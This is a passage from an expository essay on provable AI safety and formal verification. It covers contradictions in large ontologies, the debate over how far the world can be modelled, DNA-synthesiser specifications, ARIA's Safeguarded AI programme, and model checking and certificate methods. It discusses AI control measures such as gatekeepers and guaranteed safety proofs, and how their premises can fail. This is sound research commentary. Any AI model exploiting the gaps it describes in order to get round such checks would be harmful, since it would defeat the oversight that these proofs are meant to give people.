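The same argument works for any system and any specification, so a verifier with these premises can return "proved" for everything without breaking a rule of logic.

K is inconsistent exactly when it entails a falsehood such as "2 is 3". Inconsistency in first-order logic is therefore semi-decidable, and a long enough search will find any contradiction. Because consistency is not semi-decidable, a search that has found no contradiction may just need more time. For a small K, a program called a model finder can sometimes prove consistency by constructing a situation in which every premise is true. Pease and Schulz, in *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory*, report that this is not feasible for the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO), a general ontology with about 20,000 concepts and 80,000 hand-written statements in a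 language slightly richer than first-order logic.

In a decidable description logic, a reasoner can determine whether a knowledge base is consistent. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026) uses the HermiT reasoner to check the ontology of a language-model agent. The checks look for errors such as classifying "restaurant" as a kind of "city", and classes that can never have a member.

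### Contradictions in Cyc and SUMO

Large knowledge bases do contain contradictions. According to *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), the Cyc project began in 1984 and still continues. It produced the first large database of commonsense knowledge. Its public part, OpenCyc, has a first-order version in TPTP, a standard library of test problems for provers. Tammet reports that this version is inconsistent and expects the same of any commonsense knowledge base with a nontrivial structure. Adding obvious facts such as "a cat is not a dog" would make some existing ones inconsistent.

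*Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases* (Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to search for contradictions when a knowledge base is too large for a prover to handle at once. If any subset of the axioms is contradictory, the whole knowledge base is too. The program picks a symbol, selects one or more axioms that contain it, and then adds axioms that help to define the other symbols in those. A prover then spends a few seconds looking for a contradiction in the resulting subset.

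Schulz and colleagues tested a 2010 version of SUMO with 55,588 formulas. They chose 1,800 symbols, generated 48,600 subsets of the formulas, and gave the prover up to three seconds for each. The prover found 653 contradictory subsets and showed that 6,566 were consistent. It ran out of time on the other 41,381, about 85%. Every contradiction depended on the same axiom, a definition of the union of two sets that used "is an instance of" where it needed "is a member of". When they removed that axiom, they found no more contradictions.

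The same method found two contradictions in a fragment of OpenCyc. One involved seven axioms, two of which confused periods of time with geographical regions. A search of the Mizar library of formal mathematics, which has 146,700 formulas, found no contradictions. This was expected, because a computer checks Mizar's proofs and earlier experiments had used weeks of computation on the library without finding a contradiction, but it does not prove that the library is consistent.

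Pease and Schulz later ran a larger search on SUMO, which by then translated into about 2.1 million formulas. The prover Vampire searched 45,387 subsets of these formulas and found one contradiction, in a 120-step proof that involved the United Nations and a cyclone in the Southern Ocean. The cause was an axiom stating that anything located in an air stream is a gas. A bird can be in an air stream without being a gas, so the axiom should have referred to the parts of the air stream. Pease and Schulz typically find a few contradictions a year as provers improve, and say that people used SUMO productively before these were found.

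### Testing for wrong and missing conclusions

A knowledge base with no known contradictions can still support false conclusions or fail to support true ones. Álvez, Lucio and Rigau (2015), in *Improving the Competency of First-Order Ontologies*, tested for both problems with competency questions, which are statements that an ontology ought to settle. They used WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, to generate 3,556 statements that should follow from the ontology, such as that nothing is both awake and asleep. They negated each statement to get 3,556 that should not follow. They ran the theorem prover Vampire for up to ten minutes on each test, using three first-order versions of the SUMO ontology.

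| Version | Expected statements proved | Negated statements proved |
|---|---|---|
| TPTP-SUMO | 4 | 466 |
| Adimen-SUMO 2.2 | 89 | 493 |
| Adimen-SUMO 2.4 | 894 | 487 |

Using the best version of the SUMO ontology, the theorem prover Vampire proved a quarter of the statements it should have proved and 14% of those it should not have. When Vampire found no proof of an expected statement, Álvez and colleagues could not tell whether an axiom was missing or the prover needed more time. Some of the wrong proofs came from errors in how WordNet's words map to SUMO's concepts rather than from SUMO itself.

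Filling a gap in a knowledge base can expose an existing error. After Álvez and colleagues strengthened the axioms about attributes, provers derived "organisms cannot be dead". One axiom classed being dead as a form of being unconscious, and therefore as a state of consciousness. Another implied that any sentient agent with a state of consciousness is alive. The mistake was already there, but the earlier axioms were too weak for provers to derive this conclusion.

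Álvez, Hermo and colleagues later generated tests from the axioms themselves (*Automatic White-Box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies*, 2017). For an axiom "if A, then B", one test is to try to prove that A never happens, which would make the axiom useless. In Adimen-SUMO 2.4, provers proved 7,991 of 7,996 statements that should not have followed, using only 96 axioms. After nine rounds of repairs, they could prove none of 8,010 such statements. Because of a single wrong variable, one of the faulty axioms had classified the act of conducting, instead of the group being conducted, as an orchestra.

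They also tested DOLCE, another general ontology. Vampire proved that one first-order version was consistent, but the tests classed 213 of its 215 tested axioms as defective. Most were not wrong individually, but together the axioms contradicted any statement that a particular thing exists, so the version was consistent only without such statements. A knowledge base like this would pass a consistency check on its own, but any pump could be "proved" safe as soon as D named one. The check therefore has to cover K and D together.

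### Ontologies written with language models

Language models can now write such axioms faster than people can review them. *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* (2026) tested model-written definitions for two biomedical ontologies. A reasoner found contradictions in the definitions for Uberon, an anatomy ontology, even after an earlier step had checked that every term they used existed. Measures of text quality did not reveal these contradictions. The reasoner found none in the definitions for the Disease Ontology, but very few of its terms appear in strong constraints, so there was little for a definition to contradict.

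Reasoners also miss axioms that are consistent but do not mean what their author intended. *VSPO* (2025) trains a language model to write competency questions that expose mismatches between a concept's definition and its axioms. *GLaMoR* (2025) trains a model to classify whole ontologies as consistent or inconsistent, using examples with added contradictions. Such a classifier may be useful for screening, but its output is a prediction without a certificate.

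### Reasoning in spite of contradictions

Two common responses to inconsistency are to use only relevant premises and to change the logic. The first, axiom selection, mainly serves to speed up ordinary proofs, though Schulz and colleagues used it to find contradictions. It may leave out a premise that a proof needs, making the verifier incomplete. The verifier remains sound for ordinary entailment, because whatever follows from some of the premises follows from all of them. However, it can be unsound with closed-world or default reasoning. For example, if the filter leaves out the record of the nurse's tablet, the verifier will derive that there was no tablet.

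A filter can also work on finished proofs. If the contradiction a prover finds does not depend on the assumption of not-S, the premises were already inconsistent and the proof shows nothing about S. Tammet discards such proofs, and Pease and Schulz treat them as a sign that the ontology needs repair. This filter rejects the proof that used the conflict between K1 and K4 to derive that the pump is safe. But the original proof, which uses K1 but not K4, passes the filter even if K4 is true and K1 is false. A certificate is reliable only if the premises in its proof are true, and the pump's proof has few enough premises for a person to check each one.

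In *paraconsistent* logics, a contradiction does not imply every other statement. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) combines one of these logics with a language model that judges whether statements are true. On a medication-safety knowledge base, the system flagged 92 conflicts and continued to reason. Eleven concerned the claim that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, are not addictive. An ordinary consistency check could miss a false claim like this because the ontology may contain nothing that contradicts it. However, the flags depend on the language model's judgement, so they identify statements for a person to review but do not prove them false.

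Many paraconsistent logics block the second step in the proof from K1 and K4, which infers B from "A or B" and "not A". Verifiers also need that step for legitimate proofs, such as inferring "the valve is closed" from "the valve is closed or the alarm is sounding" and "the alarm is not sounding". Resolution is a general form of the same step. Tammet notes that there has been little work on automated provers for relevance logic, a related family, and keeps classical logic for that reason.

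A proof of S in a paraconsistent logic also gives less assurance, because not-S may be provable from the same premises. To rule that out, a verifier would have to show that no proof of not-S exists. With first-order premises, no search can confirm this in every case where it is true.

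## Can the physical and social world be formalised well enough for a proof to matter?

A knowledge base can be consistent and strong enough to prove the specification, but still be false. Advocates and critics of provable AI safety mostly agree about the logic but disagree about how much of the world anyone can describe in premises that are true and strong enough to prove something useful.

Tegmark makes the optimistic case in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. He thinks that trying to prevent harm with guardrails is not enough against a superintelligent adversary. In his view, "provable" should mean that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, since no AI system can break those laws. He would outlaw artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bars drugs whose makers cannot quantify the side effects.

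Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for testing Python programs, is more doubtful in another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it included in safety research, but argues that a world model only replaces one problem with another, because the developer must then show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer that people list the dangers and argue directly about whether each one is real.

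Moving a problem into a proof's premises can still help if the premises are easier to check than the conclusion. A pharmacist can measure whether the pump's fluid contains at most 2 mg per ml, but nobody can watch every possible run of the pump. In Tegmark's demonstration with Ziming Liu, a neural network learned to add binary numbers. A program then extracted the learned algorithm as Python code, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the code adds any two numbers correctly. That proof needs almost none of the many premises about the world that a proof about a virus would need.

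### Physics as a knowledge base

Critics often object that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules. Omohundro disagrees about physics, citing the physicist Sean Carroll. Carroll argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in everyday experience. He argues that they hold at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, whereas a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts.

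Even if Carroll is right, a verifier can do little with these laws directly. Physicists get from particles to fluids and transistors by successive approximations, each suited to a particular situation and often fitted to measurements. Someone who knew only the fundamental theory, and had never seen ice, would struggle to predict the forms it takes under pressure. The laws might entail that a machine is safe even though the proof is far too long to find. In practice, K would contain the approximations, which can be false outside the conditions they were made for.

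Physical laws also cannot be used to predict anything without starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, noting that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply. They would infer such facts from data, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty.

The data needed to model a whole person are far out of reach. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, with 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2024 a team that included Google scientists published a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, and at that rate a full brain would need 1.4 million petabytes. Viren Jain, one of the scientists, thought a complete map was unlikely within the next few decades.

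A proof doesn't always need a simulation. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring, which obeys ma = −kx, where m is the mass, a the acceleration, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. If v is the speed, the total energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx². Its rate of change is mva + kxv = v(ma + kx), which is zero because ma = −kx, so E is constant. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, ½kx² is at most E, and the weight never gets further than √(2E/k) from its resting point.

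This bound holds for all future time and requires only an upper limit on the starting energy, not an exact measurement. Friction in a real spring lowers the energy, so the bound still holds, but it fails if somebody pushes the weight.

Engineers can treat richer surroundings in the same way, with an *over-approximation*, a simplified description that includes every real behaviour and possibly some impossible ones. Suppose K states that a delivery robot's brakes slow it by at least 4 metres per second every second. From 10 metres per second, the robot then stops within 10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 metres. The same premise can cover dry and wet roads without describing tyres. On ice, the brakes might slow the robot by only 1 metre per second every second, and it would slide for 50 metres. Ammann wants monitors that check, while a system runs, whether observations still fit the model of its surroundings.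 Such a monitor could detect the ice, though perhaps too late to help with that stop.

Over-approximation can cover people too, for some specifications. A proof that the robot hits nobody requires K to include a limit on how fast pedestrians move, but K can leave open where they go. Nobody has a comparable limit on what a conversation might lead someone to believe.

In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues studied ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They proved for which positions and speeds a given instruction keeps the two aircraft apart, assuming that the pilot obeys and the aircraft responds as expected. They then checked the real system's instructions against this result and found some that conflicted with it. The model left out mechanical failure, but it was good enough to expose problems in a safety-critical product.

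A self-driving car is much harder to model. Seshia and colleagues point out that its designers may not even know how many people and vehicles will be around it, let alone what they will do. Manufacturers release these cars without a proof that they will never crash.

### What the Perseverance proof covered

As NASA's Perseverance rover descended to Mars in February 2021, a navigation system compared camera images with a stored map to work out the lander's position. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had checked the system's design with Questa PropCheck. Critics of provable AI safety have used the case as an example of verified software, though PropCheck checks the designs of digital circuits.

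The engineers had simulated the design with random inputs, which cannot reach every state. PropCheck instead uses model checking. If the search completes, it proves that the design has the stated properties for every legal input.

The proof assumes that whatever the rest of the spacecraft sends will be "legal", that the engineers listed the right properties, and that no transistor fails. It doesn't cover the parachute, the rockets, the Martian wind or the accuracy of the map. A proof that the lander would touch down safely would have needed bounds on all of these.

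About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and by one estimate programming and software faults account for about a fifth of the risk. If these figures are right, removing every such fault would lower the chance of failure from 50% to 40%. They are only a rough guide to Perseverance, because they include much older missions and PropCheck dealt with one component. Still, a ten-point reduction would be well worth having on a mission that costs billions.

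### Three specifications for a DNA synthesiser

Much of the debate over provable safety concerns machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro demand a proof of safety, which Hatfield-Dodds interprets as a proof that each DNA sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says such a proof would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because about 40% of the RNA in humans is still unknown, and biologists recently found RNA in the gut that assembles itself into regular shapes for no known purpose.

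Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic judge of which sequences are harmful. A biosafety board would approve sequences, and the machine would make only those, so the two sides are arguing about different specifications.

| Specification | Biology needed in K | What a proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The machine makes nothing that matches a list of known pathogens | None | Unlisted pathogens, and listed ones that someone orders in pieces |
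| The machine makes only sequences that a board has approved | None | Whether the board was right |
| Nothing the machine makes ever harms anyone | The effects of any sequence on any person, in any use | Whether the biology is true |

The first two specifications only require comparing finite strings of letters, so a simple program can decide whether each order complies. The difficulty with the first is defining a match. If only a complete genome counts, changing a single letter defeats the check. So does ordering the genome in parts, and researchers have built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic fragments. A designer could compare every run of 50 letters in an order with every run of 50 in the listed genomes. The machine would then catch most fragments, but it would also reject harmless genes that share a run with a pathogen.

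An approved list avoids this problem, at the price of delaying any research that needs a new sequence. The argument for safety then has three lines:

1. The machine makes only sequences that carry the board's digital signature.
2. The board signs only harmless sequences.
3. Therefore the machine makes only harmless sequences.

A computer could prove line 1 from the machine's design. Line 2, which contains all the biology, is a premise. Anyone who relies on line 3 is relying on the board. Line 1 is still useful because, according to Omohundro, anyone can now buy a synthesiser for a few thousand dollars that has no controls on what it makes.

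Dalrymple and colleagues propose an intermediate specification, which requires a proof that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservatively chosen bound. However, no low estimate of the risk is conservative for a sequence that nobody understands, so the machine would have to refuse it. For poorly understood sequences, this specification would therefore work much like the approved list.

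The critics are right that nobody can establish the third specification, but Omohundro is right that the first two don't depend on it. The objection that a proof would require simulating whole human bodies applies to a stronger claim than he now defends. But the advocates have made that stronger claim themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that an AI system for biochemical design would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and they presented provable requirements as the way to be sure that an AI system never lies or invents a bioweapon. Elsewhere the advocates mention synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, so their writing supports either interpretation.

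Even the narrow proof is about a design, and the machine that gets built may differ from it. Omohundro proposes hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it senses tampering, so that a machine stops working if somebody opens it. This adds premises about the sensors and the factory. The problem is worse for an AI service on the internet, because users cannot see which program is answering them. Ammann counts this among the programme's open problems. People who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it is about the system they are using. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the evidence, may help, but they would need adapting to systems of this size.

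### Premises that an adversary can break

Bridges are Omohundro's main example of the success of engineering models. Millions are standing, and some have stood for centuries, because engineers use tested rules for loads and materials. Omohundro proposes writing such rules in Lean, so that anyone can check a proof that a design follows them.

Bridge design rules work partly because the people who use them want the bridge to stay up. A designer who wanted it to fall could search for a bridge that satisfies every rule and collapses anyway. Rules also omit some hazards. In 2024 a container ship that had lost power hit Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed, killing six people. A proof that the bridge followed the design rules of the 1970s would not have protected it, because those rules did not require it to survive such a collision. Omohundro agrees that current practice would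 not withstand powerful adversaries, and wants modellers to state which class of attacker their models cover.

Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory, shows how a valid proof can rest on a false premise about hardware. Suppose a proof establishes that a program never reveals a secret key, on the premise that memory keeps whatever the program stores there. By repeatedly reading the same memory cells, an attacker can flip bits in neighbouring cells and use the changes to extract the key. Omohundro would model the electrical effect and rewrite programs so that they provably never produce the dangerous pattern of reads. That would deal with Rowhammer, but it would not identify which premise the next attacker will break.

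Some specifications are hard to formalise even when everything involved is digital. A programmer may be able to prove that a program resists every attack through its inputs, but it is harder to prove that it never triggers an unknown fault in someone else's database server, because K would have to describe every server the program might contact.

### Where the bugs in verified software lie

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) whose developers had proved them correct. Some of the bugs could crash a server or make it return wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. They also built a tool to test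 the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

Compilers show a similar pattern. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on random programs and found hundreds of bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Whenever they found CompCert producing wrong code, the bug was outside the proved part.

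So the proofs worked as intended, and the remaining faults were in the trusted base. This is encouraging for anyone who can make that base small. In HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, components such as the seL4 kernel withstood long attempts by professional attackers to break into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter.

It also takes a lot of work. A call for proposals from the ARIA programme that Ammann directs puts the proof of seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. According to the same call, proofs usually leave out the hardware because manufacturers typically describe a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of prose, and the ambiguities come to light when two processors behave differently. So even for a computer, part of K has not yet been formalised.

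### Science inside proof assistants

Some scientists have started to write their theories in proof assistants. *Formalizing chemical physics using the Lean theorem prover*, by Maxwell Bobbin and colleagues, formalises, among other theories, Irving Langmuir's theory of how gas molecules stick to a surface. Let θ be the fraction of the surface that the gas covers, and p the gas pressure. Molecules land on the free part at a rate ap(1 − θ) and leave the covered part at a rate bθ, for constants a and b. At equilibrium these rates are equal, so θ = cp / (1 + cp), with c = a/b.

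Lean checks each step of such a derivation and requires conditions that textbooks tend to skip, such as nonzero denominators. Bobbin and colleagues had to add mathematical constraints that the original publications did not state. Lean can prove that the formula follows from Langmuir's assumption that a surface has identical sites, each holding one molecule, but only an experiment can show whether a real surface behaves this way.

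Other Lean users have formalised parts of electromagnetism, quantum mechanics and particle physics in a library first called HepLean and later PhysLean. Biology also has large formal resources, but the best known are ontologies such as Uberon, which don't predict what a new protein will do to a patient.

Ammann hopes to extend formal modelling to epidemics, the climate and the economy. Even the causes are uncertain in these subjects, so the programme may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A verifier could then establish that a model's parts agree with each other and with the stated evidence. This would be useful to people who rely on the model, but it is weaker than a guarantee about the world.

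Formalising a workplace starts with asking people how it runs. HASH, a start-up working on drug supply chains for the programme, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry before building its mathematical models, according to the programme page under Ammann. A verifier can find contradictions in their accounts, but it can't detect a step that everyone forgot to mention.

### ARIA's change of course

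ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple, its first director, argued that good test results are not enough when the stakes are high. ARIA said he wanted to use general-purpose AI to build specialised systems with quantitative guarantees. The programme was to demonstrate these systems in physical settings such as energy grids, and ARIA hoped success there would build support for gatekeepers.

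The first change came in November 2025, when ARIA stopped a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. He now expected many of the abilities the team would have developed to arrive anyway, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the money. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition.

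A few months later, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though it let the existing projects finish. That work was meant to show a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface. ARIA's explanation on the programme page is that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper offers less protection if anyone can get a similar model without one. By the end of April 2026, Dalrymple had handed the programme over to Ammann after almost three years in charge and become its technical adviser (ARIA, 2026).

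The new thesis of May 2026 cites two reasons, AI progress and the fading prospect of agreement on gatekeepers. It does not give the difficulty of modelling the physical world as a reason. Dalrymple turned to software because the programme needed results sooner and information technology gives faster feedback. He suggested, among other things, a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

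Still, the choice of cybersecurity fits the critics' diagnosis, because the premises are easier to write down there. The call for proposals under Ammann covers only "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. According to the call, such attacks have a bounded surface, which people could in principle describe completely. It excludes tricking employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as a chip's power use. By the call's own estimate, pure cyber accounts for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

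The call offers £20 million. Three to six "blue teams" will build security software with machine-checked proofs, and an independent "red team" will try to break it. Each cycle lasts eight weeks, with six for building and proving, one for the attack and one for review. According to the call, the red team is included because a specification may be incomplete, the model of the attacker may omit real attacks, and assumptions in the trusted base may fail once people use the software. Fonseca and colleagues' results point to the same weaknesses.

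ARIA has since moved to quarterly rounds for the blue teams. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October 2026 as the deadline for the latest round and 30 November as the date applicants will learn the outcome. Some of the programme's theory projects have closed, but ARIA's *Funded projects* lists others as active, including work at Oxford on certifying AI agents that act in the world. Ammann's later targets still include energy, transport and medical devices, once the tools can handle them.

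## What can be proved when the check is bounded or approximate?

No automatic verification tool can settle every question about every program, so each has some limitation. Some check only the first steps of a run, and some raise false alarms. Others allow a small numerical error or a small probability of failure. How much a "no violation" result proves depends on which of these limitations the tool has.

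### Checking only the first steps

*Bounded model checking* searches for a violation within a program's first k steps. By the budget theorem, an exact check of this kind can, at worst, take about as much computation as running the program. However, the method covers all inputs at once, while a run covers only one.

The tool writes three formulas. I(s) means that s is a starting state, T(s, s′) that the program can go from s to s′ in one step, and P(s) that s is safe. It then asks a solver whether any sequence of states satisfies

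I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ).

A solution is a counterexample and includes the inputs that cause it. If there is no solution, the tool adds a step and runs the solver again. According to *Functional Reduction to Speed Up Bounded Model Checking* (2025), modern solvers save time by reusing results from smaller depths.

The state of the pump's controller consists of the minute n and the volume v, in twelfths of a millilitre. Both start at 0. Each step adds 1 to n and either 0 or 1 to v, and a violation is any state with v above 120. Suppose the programmer forgot the rule that stops the pump after 120 minutes. A check to depth 100 finds no violation, although the pump can deliver an overdose at minute 121. With the stopping rule, the state doesn't change after step 120, so a check to that depth covers every run and is a full proof.

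Some tools can confirm that the bound was large enough. Kani, a model checker for the Rust programming language, checks that no loop needs more iterations than the bound allows. *Kani* (2026) gives the example of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which loops at most 93 times on the numbers considered. Checking 93 iterations would cover every possible run, but the resulting formula is too large for solvers in practice. Kani therefore also accepts loop invariants, which let it verify a loop without unrolling it.

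The result also depends on how the tool models the program's surroundings. Engineers often replace other parts of the software with simpler stand-ins to keep formulas small. As *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) explains, a "no violation" result then covers only the executions that the bounds and the stand-ins allow.

### From k steps to every step

An extension called *k-induction* can turn a bounded result into a proof about runs of any length. It requires two checks:

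1. No run reaches a violation in its first k states.
2. Whenever k safe states follow one another, the next state is safe too.

If both succeed, every reachable state is safe. With k = 1 this is ordinary induction, which proved the pump's invariant.

Check 2 is the difficult one because it considers any k safe states in a row, including states the program can never reach. *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (Beyer, Dangl and Wendler, 2015) contains a short program in which a variable s cycles through 1, 2, 3 and 4. The program adds 1 to x when s is 1, and 1 to y when s is 2. Each time s returns to 1, x must equal y, and it always does.

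Even so, k-induction fails on this program for every k. Starting from a state with s = −k, x = 0 and y = 1, s counts upward for k steps without violating the rule, then reaches 1 with x and y unequal. When the program runs, s is never negative, but check 2 doesn't include that fact. Once the tool adds the invariant s ≥ 1, which can be found by an analysis that takes little computation, the proof succeeds with k = 4.

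If check 2 fails, the tool therefore has to report "unknown" or try a larger k. *Software Verification with PDR* (2019) notes that safety properties of software often fail this check for every k, so adding invariants is standard practice. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) applies the method to industrial controllers, which repeat one loop forever. Proofs tend to succeed with a small k for properties that don't depend on values carried over from earlier rounds, but the result for other properties may stay "unknown".

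Shortcuts here can produce false proofs. An early version of the verifier ESBMC kept most variables at their starting values during check 2, which made proofs easier to find. Beyer and colleagues showed that this version "proved" an unsafe program safe. A survey of the tool, *ESBMC* (2026), describes a better method, which calculates ranges for the variables and adds those ranges as assumptions.

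### Accepting false alarms

Calculating such ranges is a simple case of *abstract interpretation*, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The tool computes an over-approximation of the set of states that the program can reach, rather than following individual states. If this set contains no violation, the program is safe for all inputs and for runs of any length. If it does contain one, the violation may be real or may come from a state that the program can't reach.

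The pump shows how a false alarm arises. Suppose the tool records only the lowest and highest value of each variable. After one step, n and v both lie between 0 and 1, and after 120 steps both lie between 0 and 120. These ranges do not record that v is never larger than n, so they allow a case in which the pump has released 120 units by minute 5, with 115 minutes still to run. From there, v could reach 121, then 122, and so on. To avoid continuing forever, the tool replaces the growing upper limit on v with infinity and reports a possible overdose.

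An analysis that also tracks the difference between v and n shows that v ≤ n. Since n is at most 120, this proves the pump safe. Tracking more relationships takes more computing time, so much of the skill in designing these tools lies in choosing which ones to track.

### Allowing a small numerical error

Bounded model checking and k-induction usually pass their formulas to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy logical and numerical conditions. When the conditions include functions such as sine, no algorithm can always find the right answer, so the solver sometimes returns "unknown" or runs out of time.

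Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, found a way to get an answer every time. Each variable must stay within a bounded interval, and the user chooses an error δ, which can be any positive fraction. Asked whether a violation exists, the solver gives one of two answers:

- "Unsat" means that there is no violation, and this answer is exact.
- "δ-sat" means that there would be a violation if the numerical conditions could be off by up to δ.

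Where both statements are true, the solver may return either.

Suppose the pump raises the level c of a drug in the blood by 5 units an hour, while the body removes the drug at an hourly rate equal to c. Starting from zero, the level after t hours is 5(1 − e⁻ᵗ), so it reaches about 4.32 after two hours, which is below the limit of 4.4. With δ = 0.1 the solver may still report a possible violation by answering "δ-sat", because 4.32 is within 0.1 of the limit. With δ = 0.01 it must answer "unsat", which proves that the level stays below 4.4 for those two hours.

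Allowing a small error makes such a difference because undecidability over the real numbers often comes from having to tell zero from a tiny positive number. For any machine M, let a be 2⁻ᵗ if M halts at step t, and 0 if it never halts. A computer can calculate a to any precision by running M for long enough, but no program can decide for every M whether a is exactly 0, because that would solve the halting problem. Calculating a to within 1/1,000 takes at most nine steps of M, because if M is still running after that, a is at most 1/1,024.

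The intervals also have to be bounded, because otherwise a formula could magnify the tiny number. For example, ax = 1 has a solution x exactly when a is not 0, and allowing an error of a small δ does not change this if x can be arbitrarily large.

One way to build such a solver is to discard regions that cannot contain a solution. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) gives the example x = y², with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. If y is above 2, y² is above 4 and cannot equal x, so the solver discards that half of y's range. It then splits what remains and repeats, returning "unsat" if nothing is left and "δ-sat" if a small enough region survives.

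Searching for a violation in this way is NP-complete for formulas with exponentials and sines, and PSPACE-complete for those with a broad class of differential equations. The same search also makes bounded checks possible for hybrid automata. *Approximate Axiomatization for Differentially-Defined Functions* (2025) instead replaces the difficult functions with nearby ones that Tarski's arithmetic can define, then applies the ordinary decision method.

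Gao and colleagues argue that a "δ-sat" answer is useful even when there is no true violation, because a system that a tiny disturbance would make unsafe is hardly safe in practice. This argument is convincing when the conditions describe physical quantities such as speeds and drug levels. But δ also loosens conditions that are exact by definition, such as the number of doses given so far, so the apparent violation may be one that no physical disturbance could cause.

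### Certificates that are hard to find and easy to check

The equation for the drug level was easy to solve, but most differential equations have no solution that can be written as a simple formula. A certificate can often prove safety without such a formula.

A *barrier function* B assigns a number to each state. It must be at most 0 in every starting state, above 0 in every unsafe state, and never rising while it is 0 or more. B then stays at or below 0 throughout every run, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For the drug, let B = c − 5. When c is 5 or more, the body removes at least 5 units an hour and the pump adds at most 5, so B is not rising. The level therefore never exceeds 5, however long the pump runs and however its rate varies below the maximum.

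*Lyapunov functions* prove that a system settles at a resting point. Such a function is 0 at that point, and everywhere else it is positive and falling over time. With the pump at its full rate, V = (c − 5)² has these properties. Its rate of change is 2(c − 5)(5 − c) = −2(c − 5)², which is negative unless c is 5, so the level approaches 5 from any start.

When a system is too complicated for anyone to write such a function by hand, developers can train a neural network to serve as one. A verifier then checks the conditions over all states, and any state where they fail is added to the training data. Ammann considers these learned certificates a promising way to verify systems such as a power grid controlled by a neural network. If the verifier is a δ-complete solver, an "unsat" result is an exact proof that the conditions hold.

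Some learned certificates cover systems with random behaviour. Suppose the certificate is a function of the system's state that is never negative, starts at 1, never rises on average from one step to the next, and is at least 1,000 in every unsafe state. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1 in 1,000.

In all these cases, a failed search shows only that nobody has found a certificate yet. A proof applies only to the equations in K. If a patient's kidneys fail, the body removes the drug more slowly than the equation predicts, and the level can pass 5.

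### How often software verifiers reach a verdict

The annual Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, shows how well these methods work on ordinary programs. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, report on 36,402 tasks in the language C. Each task asks whether a program has some property, for example that it always terminates or that its integers never overflow. A tool gets 15 minutes of processor time per task. It earns 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for finding a real violation, but loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof. These were the top three tools overall:

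| Tool, in order of rank | Tasks solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 16,550 (45%) | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker | 21,632 (59%) | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 16,158 (44%) | 2 | 3 |

CPAchecker solved the most tasks but came second, because the scoring favours proofs and gives small categories the same weight as large ones. Nearly all the unsolved tasks ended without a confirmed verdict rather than with a wrong one. UAutomizer reported three wrong proofs, about 1 in 4,000 of its total. Errors may be more common on unfamiliar code, because the developers could run their tools on the competition's tasks and fix faults before the final round.

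Goblint, which relies on abstract interpretation, earned all its points from proofs rather than from finding violations. It proved 10,364 programs correct in 24 hours of processor time, with no wrong proofs. UAutomizer proved 11,686 correct in about 200 hours.

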